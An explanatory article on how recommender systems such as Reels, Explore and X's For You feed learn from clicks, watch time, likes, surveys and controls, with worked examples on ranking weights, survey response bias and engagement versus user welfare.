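# Training recommender systems on user feedback: how different signals change what the system learns

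## How a recommender system learns from its users

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a very large stock. It might pick the next videos in a feed, the products on a shop's front page or the articles in a news app. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on fitting such systems to human values, describes them as AI systems that tailor a set of items to the user based on past behavior, user attributes and item features. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that social media is a major application but not the only one.

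A recommender system estimates which videos a particular person will find worth watching. It bases this estimate on records of what people did with earlier videos (clicked, watched to the end, scrolled past) and partly on what they said about them. Each recorded action or answer is a *feedback signal*. Two systems with the same videos and users can produce quite different feeds if one learns from clicks and the other from survey answers.

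### From a large stock to a short list

When someone opens Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, Meta's recommender system has to choose videos within moments from a stock far too large to examine one by one. It therefore first collects candidates, then ranks them, and finally adjusts the list.

According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description of the feed, the system first gathers reels from accounts the person follows, reels similar to those the person recently interacted with, and reels from similar accounts. A lightweight model then narrows these to between 10 and 100. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes a longer process for Explore, Instagram's discovery page, which narrows up to 1,500 candidates to the best 100 and then to the final list.

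Explore's light models have a "two-tower" design, described in an engineering article by Meta (2023). One neural network (a tower) turns information about the user into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each item. Training adjusts these numbers so that a user's list is close to the lists of items the user engaged with, for instance by liking them. The system then finds candidates by searching for the item lists closest to the user's. Because an item's list is the same for every user, the system can compute it in advance, which makes the search very fast. But keeping the networks separate also means that neither receives information about the user and item together, such as how often this user has watched this author, which Meta's engineers consider usually the most powerful kind.

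A heavier model can use it, and this model ranks the remaining reels. For each reel, it predicts how long the person will watch and whether they will finish it, like it, hide it or ask to see less of the same. To create training examples, the system records what information it had each time the feed showed a reel and what the person then did. The "like" label is 1 if the person liked the reel and 0 if they didn't. Training adjusts the model so that its predicted probabilities fit these labels as closely as possible. On Explore, Meta's engineers could repeat this every hour with the newest data.

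A recommender system uses a like in two ways. The like is a label, from which the model learns how probable a like is in similar cases. It also becomes part of the person's history, which the model takes as input for later predictions. Meta lists recently liked, watched, shared and commented-on reels among the inputs to all ten predictions it describes for Reels, including the prediction of whether someone will hide a reel.

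Ranking alone could put ten clips by one creator at the top. X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its For You feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and the documentation shows why a last step after ranking is necessary. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates (X, 2026). A separate component then lowers the scores of repeated authors, and a final filter removes spam, gore and deleted posts. Other filters act before scoring, so a post from an account the user has blocked never reaches the ranking model. Explore has similar rules against showing the same author twice in a row and against potentially harmful content.

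Some newer systems combine the steps. *UNIQUE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes feeds at the Chinese search company Baidu in which a single model both finds candidates and ranks them, because separate stages lose information between them.

### The ranking score

The ranking model produces many predictions for each video, but a feed needs one order. The usual solution is to multiply each prediction by a weight and add up the results:

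score(user, video) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(action i | user, video)

Here P(action i | user, video) is the predicted probability that this user will take action i on this video, and wᵢ is the *signal weight*, which sets how much the action counts. Actions that suggest dislike have negative weights. X's documentation gives a sum of this form over 15 actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. Meta uses the same sum for Explore, with the "see less" term subtracted, and its engineers describe the result as their approximation of the value an item brings to a user. For a quantity such as watch time, a predicted number of seconds can replace the probability.

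Suppose there are three reels and three actions, weighted 1 for finishing the reel, 5 for a like and −10 for a request to see less.

| Reel | P(finish) | P(like) | P(see less) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy learning to swim | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Bicycle repair lesson | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.75 |
| Shouting match in a car park | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.60 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.45 |

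The puppy ranks first. If the score counted only finishing, the shouting match would rank first, because the person is most likely to finish it. Raising the weight on likes from 5 to 10 puts the repair lesson first, with a score of 1.25 against 1.20 for the puppy and 0.70 for the shouting match. Any of the three can therefore rank first without a change in the predictions about the person, because the ranking also depends on the weights, which someone chooses to set how much each prediction from the data counts.

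A signal's effect on a video's rank depends on its weight multiplied by the difference between the video's predicted probability and those of the other videos. Requests to see less are rare, so even a weight of −10 lowers the puppy reel's score by only 0.10. If all three reels had the same probability of a like, changing the weight on likes would not change their order.

Meta's engineers set the weights on different signals by choosing a goal metric and searching for the weights that raise it without hurting other metrics too much. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and Hu, 2025) describes a model trained to combine the signals instead at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The researchers remark that no single signal fully captures user satisfaction.

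### Kinds of feedback

The same formula can use both likes and survey answers, but they are different kinds of evidence. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with participants from seven large platforms and sorts the metrics that platforms use into six categories.

| Category | Definition | Example in a video feed |
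|---|---|---|
| Retention | A measure of whether a user actively chooses to use the service | Number of days this month on which the person opened the app |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time |
| Quality metric | A score for an item that is the same for every viewer and has a clear good or bad direction | Spam score, informativeness score |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer to a question about one item | "Was this video worth your time?" |
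| User-level survey | A user's answer about the service as a whole, or about their own attitudes | Satisfaction with today's session |
| User control | A button or setting for changing what appears later | "See less like this", block, follow |

Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons for counting a like as engagement rather than a control. Controls directly affect what the feed shows, and likes are social, since other users can see them. The first reason separates the two less clearly than the second, because a like also changes the later feed through the model, and Meta's page on Explore lists the like button among the ways to customize recommendations. Purpose is probably the better test. People press "see less" to change the feed, whereas they may like a video to please the friend who made it.

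Controls and surveys can both use the words "see more" and "see less", but they differ in who initiates the feedback. A platform asks a random sample of users about a random sample of items in a survey, while a control is always on the screen and only some users ever use it. Reports of rule-breaking also count as controls, although a report does not necessarily change what the person who filed it sees next. Unlike these signals, quality metrics need not come from users. Paid raters, classifiers trained on human labels, or hand-written rules can supply them.

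An older distinction from economics applies across the six categories. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person does, such as clicking or returning to the site. A *stated preference* is one that the person reports when asked, as in a survey, or expresses in a deliberate request, such as pressing "see less".

Since that workshop, platforms have added another kind of stated preference, the written request. Some participants had suggested that generative AI could give users a flexible way to put what they want into words. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that on October 13, 2026, Facebook began to let people describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of in the main feed and in Reels. Threads, another Meta service, accepts requests in public posts. Trattner (2026) gives an example of a request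 in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos". Clicking "not interested" on a flood video would not show whether the user objects to the source or the subject. A written request has a similar purpose to a user control, but the user chooses the terms instead of picking from a menu. Meta combines these requests with the other signals.

### What "the platform optimizes watch time" can mean

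The common claim that a platform optimizes clicks, watch time, or engagement is ambiguous, and two more terms help show how. *Retention*, in the table above, is whether users keep returning to a service, and platforms commonly measure it by counting daily or monthly active users. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference in results too large to be due to chance must come from what differs between the versions.

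Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can be an objective:

1. A *topline objective* is a goal for the whole company or a team, such as daily active users, revenue or a low share of views going to content that breaks the rules.
2. A *holdback objective* is a team's goal over 6 to 12 months. The team compares users who received its new features with a holdout group who did not.
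3. A *launch objective* is the result that decides whether a feature goes out to everyone, usually after an experiment of one to two weeks.
4. A *value function objective* is a term in the ranking formula, such as the predicted probability of a click.

The ranking formula, at the fourth level, can include watch time even if watch time is nobody's goal at the first. Engineers may weight it heavily only because they expect people who watch longer to come back more often. Conversely, a company can pursue daily active users above all else without including them in its formula, because retention is measured per person over weeks and the formula uses a number available for each video now. The levels can also conflict. For example, a change that raises clicks during a two-week test may look worse against a holdout group six months later.

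A published ranking formula therefore explains only part of how a recommender system learns from its users. X's documentation lists the predictions that go into the score, but not their weights or the results that determine whether X keeps a change to those weights. A list of weights would also soon be out of date. After Twitter's earlier release of its formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research center at Columbia University, observed that platforms adjust their weights frequently.

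### Why the subject belongs to AI alignment

Recommender systems are an unusually large working case of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Meta said in 2023 that hundreds of millions of people visit Explore alone every day, and the system that serves them learns from their reactions. Its designers cannot directly measure whether an evening of videos was worthwhile, so they train the system on what they can record. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the assumption behind this approach, that behavior is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value, and calls it effective for personalization but imperfect.

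Developers of chat assistants make a similar substitution. They start with a language model trained on a large amount of text and then apply *fine-tuning*, which is further training on data chosen to change the model's outputs. Often they also train a *reward model* to predict how well users or raters would judge an output, and fine-tune the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. The reward model works much like the ranking score in a feed. However, a feed selects among videos that other people made, whereas an assistant composes its answer, so training on reactions changes the content itself. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) draws on the history of recommenders for this reason and argues that developers of generative AI must not reduce their targets to engagement or continued use.

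In both cases, the system's choices also limit what it can learn next. If the feed never shows this person a bicycle repair lesson, they can't like one or complain about one, so the next hour's training data will contain neither response.

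## What each kind of feedback measures

Every signal in a ranking formula imperfectly measures whether a person was glad to have seen a video. Someone may watch a video of a shouting match to the end only because the title led them to expect a punch that never came. How far a signal can mislead depends on how common it is, who gives it, how much effort it takes, whether people can use it to express dislike, and how easily they can game it.

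### How often people react

Watch time is the most plentiful signal, because every view produces some. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) provides six months of records from the short-video service of VK, a Russian social network, covering 40.8 billion views by 10 million people. People spent an average of 21 seconds on each video. They liked 2.9% of the videos they saw, opened the comments on 1.2%, shared 0.6%, bookmarked 0.1% and disliked 0.03%, or about one in 3,400.

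People may dislike more than one video in 3,400. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from TikTok, attributes the scarcity of negative feedback to how little platforms show the options for giving it. The ratio of negative to positive feedback also varies widely between services. VK's users gave about 10 dislikes for every 1,000 likes, and Facebook's users gave about 5 negative reactions for every 1,000 positive ones, according to an internal analysis from 2022 cited by Cunningham and colleagues. On the streaming service Yandex Music, users gave 130 dislikes for every 1,000 likes, according to the records released in *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025). Listeners may have more reason to press dislike because a song they dislike is likely to play again, whereas viewers can simply swipe past a dull video.

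Users also rarely use the controls over ranking, apart from following accounts. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that at most a few percent of users do. One platform found that it could increase participation up to tenfold with measures such as putting the control on every item. The default setting also matters. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people turned on a setting that hides like counts when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. Neither figure measures how many people prefer hidden counts, because people who did nothing were counted as choosing the default.

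A reaction's meaning depends on who can see it as well as on the effort it takes. *Understanding WeChat User Preferences and "Wow" Diffusion* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) studied a feed in the Chinese messaging app WeChat that shows people articles their friends have endorsed with a "wow". Opening an article is private, but friends can see a "wow". People opened about 10% of the articles and endorsed about 1.2%. They were more likely to endorse an article when more of their friends had, but beyond a certain number of friends they became less likely to open it. The researchers suspect that people had already come across such articles elsewhere. If so, the endorsements partly measured a wish to join in. Users in their twenties and thirties opened and endorsed the fewest articles relative to the number they were shown, so a system that learns from these reactions learns less about them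 than about equally active readers of other ages.

| Signal | How common | Who gives it | Cost to the user | Can it express dislike? | How easily gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Common, but absent where videos start by themselves | Most people who browse | A tap | No | Easily, with a misleading title |
| Watch time | Every view | Everyone | Nothing beyond the time itself | Only by inference from a quick exit | Fairly easily, by lingering or skipping on purpose |
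| Like | A few percent of views | A minority, including some very active users | A tap, often in view of friends | No | Easily |
| Star rating | Less common than a thumbs up or down | People who chose the film and then chose to rate it | A judgment on a scale | Yes | Fairly easily, where anyone can rate |
| Item-level survey | Very rare, since platforms ask few people and few of those answer | A random sample, minus everyone who ignores the question | An interruption | Yes | Hard for users, who cannot choose when the question appears |
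| "Not interested" or dislike | Often well under 1% of views | A small minority | An extra step, sometimes in a menu | Yes | Easily, by an organized group |
| Report | Rare | People with a strong objection, or with a cause to promote | Often several steps | Yes, as a charge of rule-breaking | Easily, by an organized group |

### Why a missing click is not a dislike

Most of the time people do nothing that a button can record. Suppose someone enjoys half of the videos in their feed and likes 6% of those they enjoy. They then like 3% of everything they see, close to the rate on VK. Before any reaction, the chance that they enjoy a given video is 50%. If they do not like it, the chance becomes

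(0.5 × 0.94) / (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 1) = 48%.

The absence of a like has moved the estimate by less than two percentage points.

A missing click is harder to interpret, because a person can click only on what they have noticed:

P(click) = P(notices the video) × P(wants to watch it, having noticed it)

Suppose the repair lesson sits low on the page, where 30% of visitors notice it and half of those want to watch, so it gets clicks from 15% of visitors. The shouting match sits at the top, where 90% notice it and 20% of those want to watch, so it gets clicks from 18%. The shouting match gets more clicks, even though a visitor who notices the lesson is two and a half times as likely to want to watch as one who notices the shouting match.

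*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two layouts of the Kuaishou app. One is a page of thumbnails, where a click is a strong sign of interest. In the other, each video starts as soon as it fills the screen, so there is nothing to click and interest has to be inferred from view time. A model that treated a missing click as a lack of interest in both layouts would wrongly score every video in the second as unwanted.

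Training methods often treat videos a person never saw as *negatives*, meaning examples of what the user does not want, but the records contain no evidence of whether the user would have wanted them. The direct remedy is to show people videos at random. For two weeks, Gao and colleagues replaced some of the videos in ordinary Kuaishou feeds with random picks from a pool of 7,583, without telling the viewers, and recorded twelve kinds of reaction. This produced 1.2 million views that did not depend on the system's earlier predictions. Over a month that included those two weeks, the same 27,000 people saw 322 million videos that Kuaishou had chosen in the usual way. Random exposure is likely to remain a small supplement, since a platform that used it freely would fill its feeds with videos few people want.

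### Explicit and implicit feedback

Researchers usually call feedback that states a preference, such as a rating, *explicit*, and feedback that only reveals one, such as watching, *implicit*. They disagree about likes. Poslavsky et al. and Ploshkin et al. class them as explicit. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo et al., 2025) classes them as implicit, because people often like a post simply to show appreciation and the system has to work out what that implies for the feed. Yandex listeners seem to use likes in another way, to keep a collection of songs. Over 11 months, they gave 89 million likes and withdrew 33 million. Only 5% of the withdrawals came while they were using recommendations, compared with 42% of the likes, so the withdrawals look more like tidying a collection than reacting to a song they had just heard.

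Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms, chiefly Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, a feed of pictures and videos. Twenty-one had marked posts as "not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts so that the platform would show fewer like them, and 19 had run searches to change what came up later. The researchers call the last two behaviors *intentional implicit feedback*, which means deliberate actions that people expect the platform to interpret, made without a button designed for the purpose.

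The interviewees had reasons for preferring indirect feedback. One woman swiped past posts that did not interest her instead of marking them, because she thought a post that many people marked might not reach those who needed it. When interviewees wanted more variety, they used indirect methods in 24 of 29 cases. When they wanted to get rid of offensive or low-quality posts, they used explicit methods in 10 of 12 cases. The sample was a small group of young, active users, so it shows what people do with their feeds but not how often the public does it.

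One interviewee spent more time watching videos about snowboarding, a new interest, than videos about badminton, an old one. A model trained on watch time would treat this as a preference for snowboarding, but he may well enjoy badminton more and have decided that his feed had enough of it. Another interviewee talked loudly about certain subjects near their phone, hoping an app would overhear. The speech was intentional, but there is no sign that any system received it.

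Adding intention to the classification describes users' behavior better than the terms "explicit" and "implicit" alone, but it is of limited help to engineers because a swipe made out of boredom and one meant to influence the feed leave the same two seconds of watch time in the log. Systems also tend to treat implicit feedback as positive. After one interviewee searched for examination centers, her feed showed posts about good-luck rituals, which she did not believe in and which made her anxious.

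*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) shows that steering can change the data substantially. The researchers built a music player and analyzed the behavior of 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. The songs came in random order whatever the listeners did. Before the second session, the researchers told some listeners that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. People in the likes group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. Listeners promised personal recommendations at the end also liked or disliked more songs, and moved through the songs faster.

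Participants may have been trying to please the experimenters, but this explains only part of the result. People in the listening-time group gave fewer likes and dislikes than people who were told nothing about the algorithm, even though their instructions did not mention these. The evidence that people also manipulated their listening time was weaker and not statistically significant.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of respondents described steering their own feeds outside the study. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the written answers and its results varied widely between runs. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others avoided reacting to things they enjoyed because they feared seeing nothing else. Cen and colleagues conclude that this behavior makes A/B tests harder to interpret, since a rise in likes under a new algorithm could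 mean that users are happier or that they are working harder to correct it.

People also use feedback to influence what others see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Twitter users reported posts and accounts, or dismissed posts, to benefit themselves or a cause. Negative feedback is so rare that a few dozen people acting together can make most of the complaints about a post. Some platforms respond by capping the influence of such signals, and some have explored using trust scores for users to help decide whether a complaint should lower a post's ranking immediately or send it to a human reviewer. These defenses matter because negative feedback is otherwise valuable, and platforms at the workshop found that it often agreed closely with survey answers and quality metrics.

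### How the question changes the answer

Surveys are harder for users to game, since the platform decides who gets the question and when. But what an answer measures depends on the question. Several participants in the workshop had seen answers change markedly when a survey replaced "Does this post make you angry?" with a question about whether the post would anger people in general. A calm reader of an inflammatory post can truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second, because the second requires a prediction about strangers rather than a report of the reader's own feelings. Survey designers have long used the indirect form because people are sometimes reluctant to admit things about themselves, but a feed trained on the answers learns what its users believe about other people. Answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differ in a similar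 way.

Participants also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so a puppy video that passes the time and a lesson that saves someone a repair bill can both get top marks. A model trained on such answers gets little information to help it distinguish good videos from excellent ones. To address this, one YouTube survey used the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which gave pleased viewers four grades to choose from and everyone else one. The drawback is that "not good" covers everything from mild boredom to disgust.

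In 2017, Netflix replaced its ratings of one to five stars with a thumbs up or down. Its vice president of product, Todd Yellin, had noted a large gap between how people rated programs and what they watched, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017). A star rating is a judgment of quality, while a thumbs up or down is closer to an instruction about what to recommend. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that a thumbs-up means the member likes a title and wants similar suggestions, and that a thumbs-down means Netflix should stop suggesting the title. Thumbs also drew 200% more ratings than stars in a 2016 test with hundreds of thousands of users, as reported in Samuelson's *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (2017). However, they provide less detail, since a thumbs-up does not separate a favorite film from a passable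 one.

Platforms can also game surveys by choosing the wording. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can test wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change to the feed. Former Facebook employees have said that the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to find misinformation, but it makes the survey poor evidence that users independently asked for less of it.

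### Who answers

Even if a platform chooses at random whom to survey, some people won't answer. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google users answered roughly 2% of satisfaction surveys, and that the response rate was higher where people gave higher scores. This is *response bias*, meaning that the people who answer differ from those who don't in what the survey is meant to measure.

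Suppose 1,000 people watch the puppy video and all get a survey. If 10% of the 200 who love it answer, and 1% of the 800 who do not, the platform receives 20 answers from the first group and 8 from the second. So 71% of respondents (20 out of 28) say they love the video, compared with the 20% of all viewers who do.

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects this by weighting each answer by 1/p, where p is the probability that the person would respond. An answer from someone who responds 1% of the time counts as 100 answers, because it also represents 99 people who didn't respond.

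| Viewers | Number | Response rate | Answers | Weight of each answer | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love the video | 200 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Do not love it | 800 | 1% | 8 | 100 | 800 |

The weighted share is 200 / (200 + 800) = 20%, which is correct.

It comes out so neatly because the example supplies response rates that no platform can observe. To know that lovers of the video answer 10% of the time, the platform would need to know who loves it, including the people who said nothing. In practice it has to estimate the response rate from things it can see. Suppose it knows only who follows the puppy's owner. Of the 250 followers, 150 love the video, and of the 750 others, 50 do. With the same habits of answering as before, the followers return 16 answers, 15 of them from people who love the video, and the others return 12, of which 5 are. The response rates are then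 6.4% for followers and 1.6% for everyone else, and the weights are 15.6 and 62.5. The estimate becomes

(15 × 15.6 + 5 × 62.5) / 1,000 = 55%.

That is better than 71% but still far from 20%. Weighting removes only the bias explained by observed differences between people who answer and people who do not.

Christakopoulou and colleagues estimate the response rate from many more facts than this, including a user's recent activity, the topic and age of the item, the device and the time of day. Their neural network has two outputs, which predict whether the person will respond and how satisfied they will say they are. To train the second output, they weight each survey answer by the inverse of the predicted probability of a response. As the puppy example shows, large weights make the estimate sensitive to chance. The 800 people who do not love the video are represented by 8 answers with a weight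 of 100 each. Chance could easily have produced 5 or 11 such answers, and the estimated share of people who love the video would then have been 29% or 15%. The researchers cap the weights to limit such swings, accepting some remaining bias.

In offline tests, the correction reduced errors for people who seldom respond without increasing them for people who often do, and in an A/B test it lowered signs of dissatisfaction. Yu and colleagues found something similar at TikTok when they weighted answers to a survey that asked whether people liked a video. They measured how often the model gave a higher dislike score to a disliked video than to one that was not disliked. In the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of a response, this rose from 71% to 86%. Neither team could check its predictions against people who never answer surveys, who are the hardest to represent.

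Weighting also cannot correct for careless answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may tap at random to dismiss a survey. If these people rarely respond, their random answers will get large weights.

Random assignment in an A/B test doesn't solve the problem either, because people in both groups can still ignore the question, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out. Suppose a new version of the feed leaves everyone's opinion of the puppy video unchanged but makes the survey slightly harder to notice, so that the 200 people who love the video answer 5% of the time instead of 10%, while the other 800 answer as before. The platform now gets 10 answers from people who love the video and 8 from everyone else, so the share of respondents who say they love it falls from 71% to 56%.

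## When what people say and what they do disagree

Even if everyone answered the surveys, their answers could differ from what they watch. Suppose viewers finish the shouting match twice as often as the bicycle repair lesson but tell the platform they would rather see more repair lessons. A feed trained on watch time will show more shouting matches, while one trained on survey answers will show more repair lessons. Whether the answers deserve more weight depends on why they differ from viewing behavior.

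### Preference and welfare

In economics, a person who chooses A when B was available reveals a preference for A over B. This inference holds only if the person noticed B, understood both options and took the one they wanted. Feeds seldom offer such a clear choice, so recommender systems make a looser inference that someone who engages with a video wanted to see it and probably wants to see others like it. A stated preference doesn't require this inference, but it covers only what the person was asked about, or chose to ask for, at that moment.

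*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes, and it can differ from both kinds of preference. A man might watch car-park fights until two in the morning, say that he wants more of them, and be worse off for the lost sleep. He might never click on the repair lesson or ask for it, even though it would save him a large bill. Evidence about welfare has to come from outcomes such as mood or health. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) cites experiments in which people who stayed off social media at the researchers' request appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. Such experiments test the use of a whole service, so a platform cannot use them to decide which video to put first.

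### The argument for giving answers more authority

The case for stated preferences has four premises:

1. Much engagement is impulsive. People click, watch or scroll on before considering whether they want to.
2. A system that trains on this engagement learns the impulse along with the preference.
3. When people reflect on what such a system shows them, they reject some of it.
4. A person's reflective judgment is a better guide to what is good for them than their impulses are.

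If all four are true, what people say on reflection should count for more in the ranking than it does when engagement dominates.

The claim about reflective judgment is a value judgment, and no experiment on feeds could establish it. Kleinberg and his coauthors assume it, treating the preferences of a person's patient, forward-looking side as the real ones. This assumption has some appeal because it leaves the standard with the user. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that deferring to behavior does little to correct people's mistakes, while nudging everyone toward the same good choice ignores how they differ. They suggest algorithms could instead help each person work out what they would stand by after thinking it through. A one-tap survey answer falls well short of that, so even someone who accepts the assumption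 can doubt that surveys measure reflective judgment.

Surveys offer direct evidence on how impulsive engagement is, although they rely on people's descriptions of their own habits. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 300 Americans how they decide whether to interact with a post on Facebook's News Feed and whether to add someone from its list of suggested friends, People You May Know. People reported more deliberation when choosing friends on all nine measures, including time, mental effort and reliance on gut feeling. In another survey, of 576 adults, deliberation also varied a great deal between actions on the same platform. Not all engagement is therefore impulsive, since writing a comment takes some thought, unlike letting a video play, which takes almost none.

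### How more time can bring less value

Kleinberg and his coauthors use a mathematical model to show what happens when a platform tries only to make its users happy but judges their happiness by how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad, but the guest was hoping the host would take the chips away.

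Each user in the model has two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the video that has just played. If that video appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise *system 2*, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app. After each video, system 2 is still interested in watching more with probability q. While its interest lasts, each video is worth v to the user on average. Once the interest has gone, further videos are worth nothing. In both cases, the time spent on each video would have been worth W elsewhere.

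A visit therefore has two phases. The wanted phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and the unwanted phase, in which only impulse keeps the person watching, lasts p/(1 − p). This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the person = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected value is negative, the person stays away and both quantities are zero. The paper calls p the *moreishness* of the content, after the British word for food that makes people want another bite.

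Let W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, so the person wants to watch ten videos on average and gains 1 from each. The platform then makes its videos more moreish without making them better.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos per visit | Unwanted videos | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (stays away) | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees sessions grow from 10 videos to 19 before the user quits. Kleinberg and his coauthors prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are always longest at the point where a visit is worth nothing to the user. If the platform had instead kept p at zero and raised q to about 0.947 by holding people's interest for longer, sessions would also have grown to 19 videos, but the value of a visit would have risen to 19. Session length alone does not show which of these changes happened.

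Moreishness can be harmless if the videos that appeal to impulse are also better. If v rises from 2 to 2.2 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, the person watches one unwanted video per visit but gains 11 instead of 10. Engagement can also be a poor guide to value when impulse plays no part. A repair lesson stretched over ten episodes keeps people watching longer than a single clear one but gives them less value per minute. According to the paper, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

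Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they actually stayed. In the table's fourth row, the difference is 9 videos. But reducing this difference would be a poor goal, because the difference is zero for anyone who never opens the app.

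The model shows that the argument is coherent, but not how often real feeds resemble the fourth row. It assumes that people can forecast what a visit will be worth to them and that watching does not form a habit. If their forecasts are roughly right, retention is better evidence than session length, because people use system 2 to decide whether to come back.

### What a model learns from hurried choices

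Researchers can test whether a system learns the impulse by training two models on the choices of people who differ only in how hurried they are. Agan and her coauthors did this for the impulse to favor people like oneself. They asked 981 people to pick four films from a list of 42, each with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender. They chose names that suggested a race and a gender and assigned them at random, so the names carried no information about the films. Some people had five minutes, were warned that this was not much, and saw a clock count down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and were assured that this was plenty.

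Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, a difference that could be due to chance. Among hurried participants, the gap was 3.1 points, compared with a base rate of about 18%. The researchers then trained one ranking model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried choices, and tested both on the same other participants. The model trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the rest, and the model trained on unhurried choices placed them about one position higher.

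A ranking can enlarge a small difference in behavior. Suppose two films are equally appealing, but people choose one 21% of the time and the other 18%, and the difference is due to the recommender's name. Most choices will have nothing to do with the name. But a model that sorts by predicted choice will put the first film above the second for every user, including those who paid no attention to names.

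A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the argument less well. Their preference for own-group recommenders was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The models still favored own-group recommendations, by 1.9 and 3.3 positions respectively. Agan and her coauthors take this as evidence that a model can reveal a bias too faint to detect in the choices themselves. They may be right, but the experiment did not reproduce the earlier step in the argument, that people are more biased when they are rushed.

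They also examined Facebook, where 662 users in the United States shared their screens and rated posts among the first 60 in their News Feed from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that users rated equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 positions higher. The ratings showed no significant preference for either group. The researchers found no such gap in People You May Know, which learns from the slower decision to add a friend. A study of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found the same pattern, with a gap of 1.11 positions in News Feed.

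These results fit the argument, but the two Facebook systems differ in more than how much thought their users give. The study also asked people how much they wanted to see a post in News Feed, but how familiar the person was for suggested friends. The film experiment is therefore better evidence that haste matters. The Facebook study mainly supports the claim that a large feed can favor posts beyond what its users say they want.

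### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether people reject what an engagement-based feed shows them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Because people deliberately choose whom to follow, comparing the algorithm's selection with this chronological timeline isolates what the algorithm adds. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the tweets, and participants then rated them in random order without knowing which timeline each came from.

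The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings varied in the chronological timeline. A difference of 0.5 means the average moved by half that typical spread.

| Rating by the reader | Algorithm compared with chronological timeline |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
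| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

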